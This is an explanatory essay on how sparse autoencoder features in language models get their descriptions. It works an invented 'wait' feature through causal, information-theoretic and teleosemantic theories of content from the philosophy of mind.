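# What sparse dictionary features in neural networks are about

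## Sparse dictionaries, features and their descriptions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It splits that activity into thousands or millions of units, only a few of which are active at any moment. Each unit is called a feature, and the whole collection is called a dictionary. Training does not label the features, so a person or another language model later gives each one a short description, such as "Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". Each description is a hypothesis, and it is not obvious what would make it true or how to tell a true description from one that merely fits the examples someone checked.

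### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector, which represents what the model has computed so far about the token and its context. Each layer includes a block of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs one number per token.

Looking at the texts on which a neuron fires sometimes shows what its activation means. Often, though, the texts have nothing to do with each other, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

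The usual explanation for why a single neuron fires on unrelated things is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in detail. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent many more than $n$ properties of the input, each with its own direction. This causes interference, because when one property is present, the vector also points slightly along the directions of others. If each property is rare, two are seldom present at once, and the network can filter out the small errors. Under this hypothesis, a single neuron lies partly along many directions, so it fires on many different properties.

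Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to pass five input properties of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, as directions at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

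Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) has since reported that language models match the toy model's predictions quantitatively, including how the loss falls as the number of dimensions grows. *Representational Capacity* (2026) points to the millions of features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions. That argument is weaker than it looks, because researchers set the number of features before training. Bricken and colleagues extracted anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features from the same 512 neurons. The count matters only if most of the features are about something, and judging that requires trusting their descriptions.

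However, the directions may not be packed as evenly as the geometry suggests, since *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that features with related meanings overlap in ways that reflect that relation. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common properties, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$ if the neuron fires on only one property and $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ if it fires on two, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

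### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a large set, it should be possible to recover that set. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this for a one-layer language model, and the current method comes from their paper. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues independently developed much the same method in the same year, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

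An SAE has two halves. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes the features' activations $f(x)$, and the decoder uses them to build an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature $i$ has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, its encoder direction $e_i$, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction $d_i$. The encoder direction determines when the feature fires: its activation is $f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$, a single number that is zero on most tokens. The decoder direction is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it does fire, in proportion to $f_i$. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

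$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The decoder directions have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction.

A small case can be done by hand. Take vectors with two entries and a dictionary of three features, with $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. Let each encoder direction equal the decoder direction, let every encoder bias be $-0.05$ and the decoder bias zero, and set $\lambda = 0.1$. Now encode $x = (1, 2)$:

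- Feature 1: $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$
- Feature 2: $2 - 0.05 = 1.95$
- Feature 3: $-0.6 - 1.6 - 0.05 = -2.25$, which ReLU turns into 0

The decoder returns $0.95\,d_1 + 1.95\,d_2 = (0.95, 1.95)$. The squared error is 0.005 and the penalty is $0.1 \times 2.9 = 0.29$, so the loss is 0.295.

With three directions in a plane, there are infinitely many ways to build the same vector. Activations of 1.6, 2.8 and 1 also add up to exactly $(1, 2)$, but their loss is 0.54. The penalty selects the version with two active features. It also makes the reconstruction fall slightly short, because the exact activations 1 and 2 would give a loss of 0.30, slightly more than 0.295. So the features learned in training depend on the penalty and the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

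Real dictionaries are much larger. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained 65,536 features on vectors with 4,096 entries. On average, 85 features were active per token, and together they accounted for 84.2% of the variance in the vectors. The method has partly changed since 2023. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs with up to about a million features for Google's open Gemma 3 models. Their training penalises the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations, and the SAEs set any activation below a learned threshold to zero.

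Transcoders and crosscoders are two common relatives of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds the vector it reads, whereas a transcoder reads the input to a layer's block of neurons and rebuilds the block's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A crosscoder reads vectors from several layers or several models at once and rebuilds all of them from one shared set of features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

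Researchers again dispute how much these methods improve on neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron. Such features produce more than half of all activations in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models. Judged by its strongest activations, a neuron is about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature. It responds to a mixture of unrelated inputs mainly when it activates more weakly. Dictionaries are still clearly better at detecting narrow properties. In a search for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

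### The carrier and what it is about

Researchers use the word "feature" for two different things. Elhage and colleagues mean something in the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, when they write that a neuron responds to a single feature. Bricken and colleagues mean directions inside the network when they count features. In the blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples of both uses, sometimes within one paper, and proposed a distinction from philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal thing that does the representing, like the lines on a map, and the content is what it represents, like the territory.

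Questions about content, or what a model represents, can then be separated from questions about vehicles, the parts of the model that do the representing. For example, we can ask whether a vision model represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things separately from whether it does so with one neuron or with a direction across many. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that research on content needs a theory of why a given vehicle represents cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. McDougall and colleagues avoid the ambiguity of "feature" another way, by calling the learned directions "latents".

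From here on, "feature" means the carrier, which is one learned unit of a dictionary together with its activation and its two directions. A property is something that might be true of an input, such as being in Arabic script. The content of a feature is the property it is about, if any. A feature may have no content, because training an SAE produces only carriers. The loss contains vectors and activations, and no term in it refers to Arabic, hesitation or any other property of the text. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some deep sense made of features or features are only a convenient way to describe them.

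### What a researcher looks at

To describe a feature, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE and records where the feature fires. The results usually go on a dashboard, a web page for a single feature. Neuronpedia is a public site that hosts many of these dashboards, and its guide, *SAE Features*, lists their main parts: the texts with the highest activations, statistics on how often and how strongly the feature fires, the output tokens it makes more or less likely, and often a description written by a language model.

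Bricken and colleagues examined these parts for a feature they called A/1/3450. Its top-activating texts are in Arabic script, but its activation histogram, which counts how many tokens produce each level of activation, shows that it also fires on other text. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share ranges from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5, so someone who saw only the strongest activations would think the feature more specific to Arabic script than it is. The feature also doesn't fire on some instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", and another feature fires in exactly those places.

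To find the promoted tokens, the researcher follows the decoder direction through the rest of the model to the output and computes which next tokens it makes more likely. For A/1/3450, these are Arabic characters and fragments of them. This is independent evidence, since the SAE wasn't trained on the model's output. Inputs and promoted tokens also match for an apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues studied. It fires almost only on apostrophes, and removing it lowered the model's prediction of "s", which follows the apostrophe in words like "let's", more than that of any other token. But "apostrophes" is too broad a description, because other features handle the ones in "we'll" and "don't".

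The texts that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes don't always reveal equally much about its content. One feature on Neuronpedia promotes "Dashboard", "dashboard" and "dashboards" far above everything else, and a reader can guess its content from that list alone. Another feature belongs to a version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its description on Neuronpedia, written by the language model GPT-4o mini, is "instances of uncertainty or hesitation in reasoning". The feature fires on about three tokens in a thousand, and the tokens it promotes include "elman", "uze" and "ceae", all with tiny weights. Nothing in that list suggests hesitation, so the description rests entirely on the texts that activate the feature.

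### A feature that fires on "wait"

Suppose a researcher finds a similar feature in a dictionary for such a model. This feature is invented, and it will serve as the example throughout. Its top-activating texts are all worked solutions to mathematics problems, and in each of them it fires on the word "wait", as in "17 × 6 = 112. Wait, 17 × 6 is 102." Four descriptions suggest themselves:

1. the word "wait"
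2. expressions of hesitation, such as "wait", "hmm" and "hold on"
3. a writer correcting a step
4. reasoning in general

All four descriptions are true of every text the researcher has seen. They are correlated descriptions, which means the properties they describe are different but usually occur together. More texts of the same sort would not separate them, but texts with only some of the properties would. "Please wait in the lobby" contains the word "wait" but no hesitation, correction or reasoning. "Hmm, I'm not sure about this" expresses hesitation but doesn't correct anything. "That should be 102, not 112" makes a correction without using the word. A smooth derivation is reasoning without the word, hesitation or correction.

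These properties don't always occur together in text written by real models either. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" in a model's reasoning by whether it comes before or after the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, "wait" tends to start a reconsideration or extend the line of thought. After it, the model has usually reached its solution and is checking or summarising, so there may be no mistake to correct.

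Researchers face the same choice with actual features. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder of 32,768 features on a DeepSeek-R1 model and its base version, and picked out the 50 features that most raise the probability of "wait" as the next token. In the texts that activate these features most strongly, the peaks are mostly on "wait" and "But". Troitskii and colleagues connect this with backtracking, although their best guess is that many of the features simply help to produce the word. Galichin and colleagues began with ten words typical of reasoning, took the 200 features most active around them, and after reading the dashboards judged that 46 reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection. A feature that tracked only the vocabulary could also have been among the 200, so the case for the richer descriptions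 depends on the reading of the dashboards and on later experiments. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a supposed reasoning feature that also fires on an account of painting a room.

For the "wait" feature, a researcher needs to know what would make one of the four candidate descriptions right and the others wrong, how to test a candidate against the model beyond checking that it fits the top texts, and on what grounds to rank one above the rest if several pass. The tests can't be judged without some answer to the first question. For example, predicting the feature's activations well is evidence for a description only if what the feature is about depends at least partly on what activates it.

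## Meaning as what activates a feature

On the simplest account, a feature is about whatever reliably activates it. Researchers usually assume this when they describe a feature by what its activating texts have in common. If this account is right, the method is sound in principle and the remaining difficulties are practical, such as collecting enough varied text.

Philosophers have worked on the same idea since the 1970s as a theory of thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, causal theories start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause the mental representations involved. These theories are attractive because causes are ordinary physical facts, so a brain state can have content without anyone interpreting it. Which inputs activate a feature is also an ordinary fact about a network, and we can apply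 the theory to features without assuming that language models think.

### Information and probability

The philosopher Fred Dretske put the idea in terms of probability. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it, a signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

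where $k$ is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. For a feature, $r$ is the feature firing, $s$ is the token in its context, and $F$ is a candidate property.

Few features would meet this standard. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, for example, is sometimes highly active on other text, so strictly it doesn't carry the information that a text is in Arabic script. In *Probability and information*, Suppes thought Dretske was wrong to require a probability of 1, but didn't think this mistake undermined the general plan. The obvious way to relax the definition is to score each property by its probability given that the feature is active, and to pick the property with the highest score.

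Suppose a researcher runs the invented "wait" feature over 100,000 tokens of worked solutions and sorts them by hand:

| Kind of token | Tokens | Feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| "wait", opening a correction | 90 | 90 |
| "wait", not opening a correction | 10 | 5 |
| another word, opening a correction | 10 | 5 |
| anything else | 99,890 | 0 |

The feature fires on 100 tokens. Of these, 95 are "wait" and 95 open a correction, so both properties score 0.95. The feature also fires on 95 of the 100 "wait" tokens in the text and on 95 of the 100 tokens that open a correction. Because the counts are identical, any score that compares the feature with one property at a time will give a tie.

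If a probability of 0.95 were enough, the feature would carry the information that the token is "wait" and the information that it opens a correction, but not the information that both are true, which has a probability of only 0.90. Dretske found that unacceptable, which is partly why he insisted on a probability of 1. He also thought any lower threshold would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones, for example, doesn't know that it is red.

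Dretske answered the worry that nothing reaches 1 in practice by saying that we hold some conditions fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could break, but we ignore that possibility when we read the voltage. With a feature, somebody has to decide which texts count as possible, and the decision affects the result. In a corpus of worked solutions, "reasoning in general" is certain before the feature fires, so the feature carries no information about it. If we add novels and recipes on which the feature doesn't fire, "reasoning in general" scores 1, higher than both of the alternatives.

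### Disjunction and error

Suppose that horses usually cause a certain mental state in someone, and one night a cow causes it. The person seems to have mistaken a cow for a horse. But Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* explains that if a state is about whatever can cause it, this one is about horses or cows, and there was no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory provides no grounds for excluding another "or". The same problem arises for the "wait" feature, which sometimes fires on "hmm". It might be about "wait" and misfire on "hmm", or it might be about "wait" and certain cases of "hmm". Any feature can be fitted perfectly by a long enough list of such cases.

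The theory therefore can't account for error, because a feature that is about whatever activates it can never misfire. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, notes that correlations can be more or less reliable, but "there is no sense to the notion of a miscorrelation". A thought can also be caused by something it isn't about without any error. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can make someone think of dogs, but the thought is about dogs, not the question. A feature for dogs might well fire on that question too.

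One reply is to count only causes that operate under good conditions, such as daylight and a short distance. But then the state might be about horses in daylight rather than horses, and we would still have to explain why it keeps the same content after dark. Dretske appealed instead to what the state came to carry information about during learning. A child who has learned what birds are and then calls an airplane "bird" has made a mistake, because the state developed to carry information about birds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor objected that an airplane would also have triggered the state if one had appeared during the lessons, so we could equally say that the child learned "bird or airplane". Other philosophers appeal to the state's function.

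### Distance

A feature's firing also has a chain of causes, some more distant than others. For example, someone might make a mistake in a calculation, notice it and write "Wait, 17 × 6 is 102." The mistake, the sentence, the token and the activation vector all help cause the feature to fire. On Dretske's account, information passes down the whole chain, so the feature can carry information about every stage.

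Describing a feature as "a writer correcting a step" makes it about something a person does, while "a phrase typical of corrections" makes it about text. A textbook author who adds a fake slip to make a solution look natural produces the phrase without correcting anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that some internal states of a model trained on text can be about the world, particularly in models that developers have fine-tuned with human feedback, and that adding images or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

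Reliability alone favours the nearest cause. A feature fires exactly when $e_i \cdot x > -b_i$, that is, when the activation vector extends far enough along the encoder direction. This condition scores 1 in both directions, and no earlier cause can score higher. An account based only on reliability would therefore give the encoder's formula as the feature's content, which is correct but useless as a description.

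### Properties that occur together

More text might settle whether the feature is about "wait" or about corrections, because one sometimes appears without the other. But one property can also guarantee another. Any signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and Dretske accepted that a signal has no single informational content.

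He did distinguish laws from accidents. If every sphere nearby happens to be plastic, a state that depends lawfully on shape and not on material can carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. Accidental matches are a risk in large models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) cites a proof that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property grows as models scale. In a dictionary of a million features, a few may match almost any property by chance.

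Properties linked by law are harder to deal with. Water always contains oxygen, so we need a reason to say that a child has learned to recognise water and not oxygen. Dretske's answer was to test the child on rust and air, which contain oxygen but aren't water. What the child has learned depends on which properties of the samples cause the response. Experiments that change a model's input apply the same reasoning to features.

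Another difficulty is choosing between a general property and its special cases. Every correction in a worked solution is also a piece of reasoning, so when the feature is active, "reasoning" is always at least as probable as "correction". Scoring descriptions by that probability therefore favours the more general ones, up to "text". Scoring them by how often the feature fires when the property is present favours narrow ones, such as "wait" opening a correction, where the table shows the feature firing in all 90 cases.

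The philosopher Robert Rupert's best test theory uses this second direction, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this theory, a mental term refers to the natural kind whose members are most effective at causing it, even if another kind causes it more often overall. Rupert considers only natural kinds, such as dogs, which excludes artificial combinations like "fox on a dark night at a distance". This restriction helps little with language model features, because neither the word "wait" nor the correction of a step is a natural kind.

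Dretske's theory, as Fodor explains it, identifies a state's content with the most specific information the state carries. For the texts the researcher first saw, that would be the word "wait" expressing hesitation and opening a correction in a piece of reasoning. This content combines all four candidate descriptions, so the theory doesn't single one out.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the observation that some causes depend on others. Cows cause "horse" states only because horses do. If horses stopped causing them, lookalike cows would stop too, whereas someone who learned to tell the animals apart would still respond to horses. Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, sets out the conditions that Fodor gave in 1990. A state $X$ means the property $P$ if:

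1. It is a law that $P$s cause $X$s.
2. $P$s actually cause some $X$s.
3. If anything other than a $P$ causes $X$s, it does so only because $P$s do, and not the other way round.
4. Things that are not $P$s actually cause some $X$s.

The dependence in condition 3 has to hold at a single time. A bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean food. Condition 4 allows for error and for harmless associations.

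We can test for dependence in a network by breaking the link between one input and a feature, then checking whether another input still activates the feature. Suppose the "wait" feature also fires on the misspelling "wiat", because the model's early layers turn the misspelling into roughly the vector for "wait". If we changed the model so that "wait" no longer activated the feature, "wiat" would stop activating it too. If we only removed the early step that handles the misspelling, "wait" would still activate it. So of these two inputs, the feature is about "wait", and its firing on "wiat" is a misfire.

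It is harder to choose between "the word 'wait'" and "a writer correcting a step". Suppose that the word adds 3 to $e_i \cdot x$, that a correction adds 2, and that nothing else matters. The activation then depends on the encoder bias:

| Encoder bias | Word alone | Correction without the word | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| −2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a bias of −2.5, the word can activate the feature alone, but a correction can activate it only together with the word. Fodor's theory therefore favours "the word 'wait'" as the content, even though the feature fires five times as strongly when there is also a correction, and its top-activating texts would all be corrections. With a bias of −1, neither cause depends on the other, so neither qualifies as the content, and the feature is at most about "the word or a correction". With a bias of −4, each cause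 needs the other, so only the combination remains as a candidate. On this theory, the feature's content therefore depends on its bias, which is learned when the dictionary is trained.

The recurring objection to Fodor's theory is that it assumes what it should explain. According to the theory, foxes cause a "dog" state only because dogs do. The natural explanation, that people mistake foxes for dogs, presupposes that the state already means "dog". This objection is weaker for networks if researchers can find a mechanism, like the one for "wiat", that they can describe without mentioning meaning.

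Two other objections are stronger for networks than for brains. The first is that horses cause "horse" states only through light and nerve signals, so Fodor's theory seems to imply that the states are about those nearer causes. Fodor replied that almost any glimpse or whiff of an animal could cause the state, so there is no definite list of signals for it to be about. *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) disputes this reply. The reply also doesn't work for a feature, because a feature has one precisely defined nearest cause, $e_i \cdot x$.

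Adams and Aizawa also pointed out that a microelectrode could trigger a brain state whether or not dogs ever did. Researchers routinely do the equivalent in networks. They can make the "wait" feature fire on any text by adding its encoder direction to the activation vector, and this would work even if the word "wait" had no effect on the feature. On a strict reading, every feature therefore fails condition 3. Excluding such interventions seems reasonable, but the reason for excluding them can't already assume which causes determine content.

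### Noise, false positives and misrepresentation

Interpretability researchers sometimes call a weak activation noise, or an odd one a false positive. Calling weak activations noise treats strong activation as the good condition, under which only the right causes operate. Unlike daylight and short distances, this condition can be specified as a numerical threshold, without mentioning what the feature means. But someone still has to choose the threshold. If the "wait" feature has a bias of −2.5, it fires at 0.5 on the word alone and at 2.5 on the word in a correction. A threshold of 1 would turn a feature that fires on every "wait" into one that fires only on corrections.

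An activation can be a false positive only if the input doesn't match what the feature is about. On the causal account, a feature is about whatever activates it, so a mismatch between an activating input and the feature's description always counts against the description. Anyone who counts the mismatch against the feature instead is relying on another account of content or on a description they have already accepted.

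*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue between John and Steve, presents this as an obstacle to interpretability in general. John imagines an image model with a vector for horses. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the model mistakes the cow for a horse and cleans up the picture accordingly. A researcher looking for a vector that is active if and only if there is a horse would reject this one or call it polysemantic, although the model was simply wrong. John complains that interpretability methods are mostly correlational and so can't distinguish a polysemantic vector from a horse vector that the model has misapplied. Landau and Keren make the same point about studies that compare representations across models. John and Steve discuss a remedy that appeals to function by looking at what training optimized the vector for.

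Several commenters disagreed about where the problem lies. One separated misrepresentation from mismeasurement. If an SAE's cat feature fires on raccoons, the model's own cat detector may confuse the animals, or the detector may be fine and the dictionary may have captured it badly. So an odd activation could come from an error in the description, the dictionary or the model, and a list of activating texts isn't enough to tell which. Another commenter doubted that training pushes any single component towards a tidy meaning. A network could recognise objects well with units for "horse or night cow or submarine" if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. A third argued that researchers need to know what a part of the model does, and that there is no one right semantics for it.

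The most useful reply proposed a test for error. A "horse" neuron that fires at a cow seen at night is mistaken only if its firing leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. If the prediction is an even chance of brown fur or black-and-white spots, the neuron may simply mean "horse or cow at night". This test makes error possible without an outside interpreter, but it depends on what follows from an activation. By this test, the "wait" feature misfires on "Please wait in the lobby" if it leads the model to predict a correction that never comes.

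## Meaning as function or use

A fuel gauge stuck at half full when the tank is empty is wrong, because its function is to show how much fuel there is. If the internal states of brains and networks also have functions, a state can be about one thing even when something else has activated it, a possibility the causal accounts struggled to allow for.

According to teleosemantic theories, which Landau and Keren associate with Ruth Millikan and with Dretske's later work, evolution or learning gave brain states their functions by keeping the states that guided successful behaviour. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of a frog that snaps at small black things flying past. The habit survived because those things were usually flies, or at least food. A frog that catches a small black object it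 can't eat has therefore failed, even though its snapping had the normal cause. The example leaves open whether the frog's target is flies or anything nutritious.

Because these theories rely on history, they have an odd consequence. If lightning struck a swamp and happened to assemble an exact copy of a person, the copy's brain would work just like the original's, but its states would have no content because neither evolution nor learning had shaped it. According to Landau and Keren, the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts this but adds that the copy's states would acquire content once it began to learn from feedback. His addition helps these theories apply to neural networks, which didn't evolve but do have a training history.

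Teleosemantic theories also differ over which mechanisms' functions determine what a state is about. Some use the function of the mechanism that produces the state, and others use the functions of the mechanisms that consume it, meaning those that respond to it. On the consumer version, a state is about whatever has to be true for the response to succeed. If the "wait" feature fires on "Please wait in the lobby" and later layers then predict a correction, this version counts the firing as a misfire, even though the layers that produced the activation may have worked perfectly.

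### How Shea's account ranks correlated properties

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, develops a theory that starts from task functions. A task function is an outcome that a system produces reliably across varied conditions and that has been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by its contribution to keeping the system going. In this theory, a state is about the condition that explains how the system achieves the outcome. The state can be linked to this condition by a correlation or by a structural correspondence, like that between a map and a territory. A correlation must hold for a single underlying reason, which excludes coincidences, and must explain the system's success directly, not just by accompanying another correlation that does.

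This last requirement can separate properties that occur together. In the earlier count of 100 tokens where the "wait" feature fired, the word and the correction tied on every score that considered one property at a time. Two possible effects of the feature show how the requirement could separate them, assuming the model's task is to predict text.

In the first case, we assume that the text restates an earlier step after every correction and nowhere else. The feature raises the probability of a restatement from 0.2 to 0.6. Where a restatement follows, the prediction loss falls by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Where it doesn't, the probability of what actually follows drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and the loss rises by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. In the second case, the feature raises the probability of a comma by the same amount, and a comma follows every "wait" but none of the other words.

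| Where the feature fires | Times | Change in loss if it promotes a restated step | Change in loss if it promotes a comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wait", opening a correction | 90 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| "wait", not opening a correction | 5 | +0.69 | −1.10 |
| another word, opening a correction | 5 | −1.10 | +0.69 |

Suppose a feature activates on a word that usually opens a correction. On Shea's account, the feature's content depends on what it promotes, even if its activations stay the same. If it promotes a restated step, it helps when there is a correction and does harm when the word appears without one. The word usually accompanies success, but only because it usually opens a correction, so the feature is about corrections. If the feature promotes a comma instead, the same reasoning makes it about the word.

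The other two candidate descriptions fit less well. "Reasoning in general" is true of all 100 tokens on which the feature is active, but also of the 99,900 on which it is inactive, and a model that predicted a restated step after all of them would perform badly. "Expressions of hesitation" probably covers the five uses of "wait" that don't begin a correction, where promoting a restated step makes the model's predictions worse.

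The ranking depends on knowing the feature's effect, and a real feature might promote both commas and restated steps. The ranking also can't distinguish "a correction" from "a passage followed by a restated step", because the two always occur together in the example.

### Harding's criteria

Applying any such theory to a real model requires tests. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria that most theories of content share in some form. A pattern of activations $h$ represents a property $Z$ if:

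1. **Information:** the activations carry information about $Z$.
2. **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about $Z$ for a particular input.

A researcher can test the first criterion by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$. If half the test tokens open a correction, $H(Z)$ is one bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about corrections.

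To test the second criterion, the researcher intervenes on the activations so that they carry less information about $Z$ but as much as before about everything else, then checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with 99% probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If the researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the model should move towards 50% for each. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also make the output worse, but would not be evidence that the model had used that information.

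For the third criterion, the researcher corrects the information instead of removing it. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the researcher suspects this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations to indicate a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Similarly, if the "wait" feature is about corrections and misfires on the sentence about the lobby, changing the activations to indicate no correction should improve the model's predictions there.

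Correlated properties are mainly a problem for the second criterion, because removing information about corrections may also remove information about the word "wait". Harding mentions running the test on inputs that have one property but not the other. She allows that if no intervention can change one property without changing the other, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

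*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) objects to tying representation to success. Someone who follows a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. Yetman therefore requires only that a representation enable robust behaviour related to the property, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. Yetman also drops Harding's third criterion, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing. These weaker conditions may be enough to show that a model has representations. But Yetman leaves open how their content is determined, and without success as a condition, nothing in the example above would determine whether the content is corrections or the word.

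### Whose training gives a feature its function?

It isn't obvious where a dictionary feature's function would come from. Developers trained the model to predict text, and researchers later trained the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to reconstruct the model's activations, without changing the model.

If the SAE's training gives a feature its function, then the decoder is the part that consumes the feature's activation, and it succeeds if it brings $\hat{x}$ closer to $x$. This requires the activation vector to have a component along the decoder direction $d_i$. Every feature would then be about a component of an activation vector rather than about Arabic script or corrections. That description is no more useful than the encoder's formula.

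Alternatively, the model's training confers the function. Content then belongs to the states that the model's later layers use, and a feature is a researcher's measurement of such a state. A description of the feature is true if the feature measures the state well and the state has the content described. This seems the better answer, because the descriptions are supposed to explain the model, and the model would behave the same way if nobody had trained an SAE on it.

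A drawback of this view is that some features may have no content at all. Williams repeats an example of Shea's in which neurons differ slightly in colour. Their shades might happen to match some pattern in the world, but they don't represent it, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Similarly, a direction in a network can have no effect on later computation. A later unit with weights $w$ receives $w \cdot x$, so if $w \cdot d_i = 0$ for every unit that reads the vector $x$, adding any amount of $d_i$ to it changes nothing (ignoring the rescaling that many models apply between layers). The condition must also hold for units that read the vector while the model processes later tokens.

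For example, activation vectors might have two entries that both increase when the text contains a correction, while later layers use only the first. A feature with encoder direction $(1, 0)$ and another with $(0, 1)$ would fire on the same texts and receive the same description. A probe could also detect corrections equally well from either entry. But only the first entry passes Harding's test of use, so only the first feature has content for the model.

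A company could still use the second feature to flag corrections in a monitoring tool, which would give it a function in that tool. The feature would then detect corrections, even though the model still wouldn't represent corrections with it. Many directions probably fall between these extremes, with later layers using them weakly or only in some contexts. Researchers can investigate these cases with experiments on the model's output.

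### Text or world

Even if a model's training determines its tasks, training usually has several stages with different measures of success. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Developers then fine-tune many models with human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores become the reward. Harding notes that it is unclear how to treat the separate stages when identifying a model's tasks.

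Williams illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails at the task of naming the capital but succeeds at the task of continuing text as people would. Pretraining rewards only continuing text as people would, even when the most likely continuation is false.

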